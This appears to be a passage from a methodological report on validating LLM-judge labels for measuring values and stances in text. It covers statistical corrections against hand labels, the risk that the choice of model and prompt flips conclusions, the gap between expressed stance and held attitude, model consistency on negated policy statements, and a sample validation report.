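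In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by nine points. Their correction method, using 100 hand labels, removed the bias. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

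All of these corrections move the score towards the human labels, so mistakes in those labels carry over into it. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address the common case where two annotators label a sample and an expert settles only some of the labels. They use the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the judge. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

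Chew and Williams's method requires the expert to review some texts on which the annotators agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. Many teams break this requirement by sending the expert only the disagreements. For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the stated procedure would produce, so a corrected score for free speech is correct only relative to one set of guidelines.

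### How often the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

Without a correction, a conclusion can depend on which judge and prompt the researcher chose. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, including stance detection, with 18 language models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion based on a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion based on human labels, either on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

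With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, the tests missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The researchers' overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of case, which is 31% for GPT-4o. The smallest models reached 50%, and random labels 53%.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68% of the real differences. Choosing among only the seven best models still allowed false positives for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

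Highly accurate labels still led to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had a weighted F1 of 93% but led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. This may be because, under the misclassification formula, a few errors can create or hide a difference between two groups if most of them fall in one group. The risk of a wrong conclusion was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed more.

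Some of these "wrong" conclusions reflect only a small change in the evidence. If human labels give a p-value (the usual measure of statistical significance) of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the result crosses the usual 0.05 threshold and the conclusion flips. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest near this threshold, at around 70%, but it remained substantial far from it. The study also removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct, so it doesn't show what happens with texts that divide readers. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, though the gains from larger models were levelling off in the study.

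Baumann and colleagues report that prompt style accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This is weaker evidence that prompts don't matter than it seems, because all the factors together explained only 15% of the variation. The analysis also held accuracy constant, so it didn't count any reduction in risk that a prompt achieved by raising accuracy.

Hand labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 of them and no model labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase comes from margins of error wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty. More surprisingly, 1,000 hand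 labels alone did better on average than the corrections, although a correction with a well-chosen weight should never do much worse than hand labels. The corrections may do worse because they have to estimate extra quantities from small samples.

### From what a text expresses to what its source holds

Even a perfectly corrected score describes only what texts express. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a stance, which is a public statement, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. People can hide an attitude, exaggerate it or never write about it.

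Joseph, Shugars and colleagues compared the stances people expressed in tweets with their survey answers in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021). They had survey answers from 1,129 Americans who had shared their Twitter names, and five of the researchers labelled 1,372 of these people's tweets for stance on Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. When they labelled a tweet pro-Trump, or opposed to masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the person's survey answers agreed with the label over 90% of the time, excluding people whose answers were neutral.

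The annotators struggled mainly with neutral people. On the survey, 44% of respondents counted as neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, but the annotators recognised almost none of them from their tweets. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the researchers counted people who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral. People can also change their minds between a tweet and a survey. Some tweets also give the wrong impression of a person's view. Many parents complained about teaching their children at home during lockdown, but many of them supported the lockdown.

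A corpus also leaves out people who don't post. Of the 15,160 valid Twitter accounts that respondents supplied, about 9% had tweeted about vaccines and 22% about Trump. A score built from posts about free speech would likewise cover only the people who post about it, and would probably make them look more divided than they are.

It is less clear what holding a value would mean for a language model. At a minimum, its answers shouldn't depend on the wording. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. Models were asked to agree or disagree with each statement, with paraphrases of it, and with negated and opposite versions. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original and to the new version. Kappa should be near 1 for paraphrases and near −1 for negated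 and opposite versions.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students across paraphrases, but it often agreed with both a policy and its negation. These models are old, and the newer models in the 2026 test of reworded policy statements contradicted themselves less often. The students' scores also show that people are not perfectly consistent.

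Ceron and colleagues also distinguish a bias, a stable preference on a particular policy, from a worldview, a consistent position across related policies. In their stable answers, the models agreed most often with left-wing parties. The larger models favoured a bigger welfare state but also tougher law and order, and took no clear position on migration. A single score for "left-wing values" would have hidden these differences between policy areas.

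Han, Choi and colleagues raise a different objection in *Value Portrait* (2025). Most benchmarks label a text with the values that annotators perceive in it, without checking whether people who hold those values would agree with the text. For example, annotators might see tradition in the advice "Ask your parents before you decide", but people who care little about tradition might endorse it as often as people who care a lot.

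Han and colleagues collected replies to real questions from chatbot users and advice seekers. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a standard values questionnaire. A reply counts as evidence of a value only if people who score high on that value tend to identify with the reply. Using this benchmark on 44 language models, the researchers found more emphasis on benevolence, security and self-direction than on tradition, power and achievement.

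Linking the labels to people's reported values is a real improvement, but the link comes from people and may not carry over to models. A person may identify with a reply because of a value that also guides their other choices, while a model may favour the same reply because it resembles the helpful answers in its training data. To claim that a model holds a value, a researcher would also need to find the same preference in other tasks, including ones where acting on the value means giving up something else.

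### A minimum validation report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting scores from LLM judges, and Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the models, prompts and tests in advance and reporting everything tried. A report of an alignment score also needs to define the value precisely and state exactly what is being claimed. The table combines these requirements and applies them to the comparison of models A and B, assuming that every answer takes a side.

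| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | B's answers express support for free speech more often than A's |
| Value proposition | "People should be free to speak their minds", with written rules for borderline cases |
| Texts | 20,000 answers per model to the same neutrally worded questions, with no role-play |
| Label shares | All labels, including "neither", for each model |
| Hand-labelled sample | 400 random answers per model, with the annotators' agreement and how they settled disputes |
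| Judge's errors for A | s = 80% (±5 points), c = 80% (±7) |
| Judge's errors for B | s = 65% (±5), c = 80% (±12) |
| Raw scores | A 62.0%, B 60.5% |
| Corrected scores | A 70% (±4), B 90% (±3), by prediction-powered inference with the best λ |
| Sensitivity | Corrected scores for every judge and prompt tried, and for the negated proposition |

Researchers need to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of text. Here J is 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, a difference of 0.15 with a margin of 0.16, so a test of J alone could not rule out that the judge works equally well on both. The difference in s is also 0.15, but its margin is only 0.07, which is small enough to show that the judge does not work equally well on both. The estimate of c for B is rough because only 40 of the 400 sampled answers oppose free speech. If a more precise estimate of c matters, the researcher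 can hand-label more of the answers that appear to oppose free speech and weight them to account for their chance of selection.

The report should also give the result from the hand labels alone. For B, that result is 90% with a margin of 2.9 points. Adding 20,000 labels from the judge reduces the margin only to 2.8, so the researcher could have scored B without the judge.
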